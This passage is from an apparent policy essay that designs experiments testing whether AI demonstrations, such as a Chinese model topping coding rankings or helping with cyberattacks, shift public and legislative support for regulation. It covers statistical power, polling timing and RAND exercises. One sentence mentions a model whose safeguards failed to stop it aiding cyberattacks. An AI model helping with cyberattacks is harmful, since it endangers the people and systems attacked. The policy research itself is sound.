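A direct test would tell people about a real demonstration and randomly vary the description. K3, a Chinese model, would work well because a researcher could truthfully describe it in two ways. Some participants would read that a Chinese model had topped a ranking of coding ability. Others would read that its safeguards had not stopped it from helping with cyberattacks. Other groups would read similar descriptions of an American model, and a control group would read about neither model.

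Participants would then vote on specific measures, such as a compulsory 30-day test before release with fines for violations, or a treaty with inspections. They would also need the option of export controls or more research funding, because someone alarmed by China may want to restrain China rather than American companies. Asking how likely they think China is to comply with a treaty would help show whether the demonstration had changed their trust in China or their view of the stakes. The researcher should repeat the questions a month later to see whether any change had lasted.

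Such a study would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a five-point change in support for a rule that about 60% of people favor. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but Congress has only 535 voting members. An experiment on 200 state legislators, split into two groups, could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

A pollster who interviews people every day could also compare answers from just before and just after an unexpected release. This would measure the effect of real news coverage, but only if nothing else happened at the same time that could also change people's answers. It would have failed for K3, which came out within a day of the Hugging Face disclosure.

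RAND could adapt its exercises by presenting half the groups with a Chinese breakthrough and the other half with an American accident, keeping the rest of the scenario the same. But each group makes only one joint recommendation, so even 52 sessions would reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. The transcripts might be more useful than the count of recommendations, since they would show which arguments changed people's minds before their group made its recommendation.
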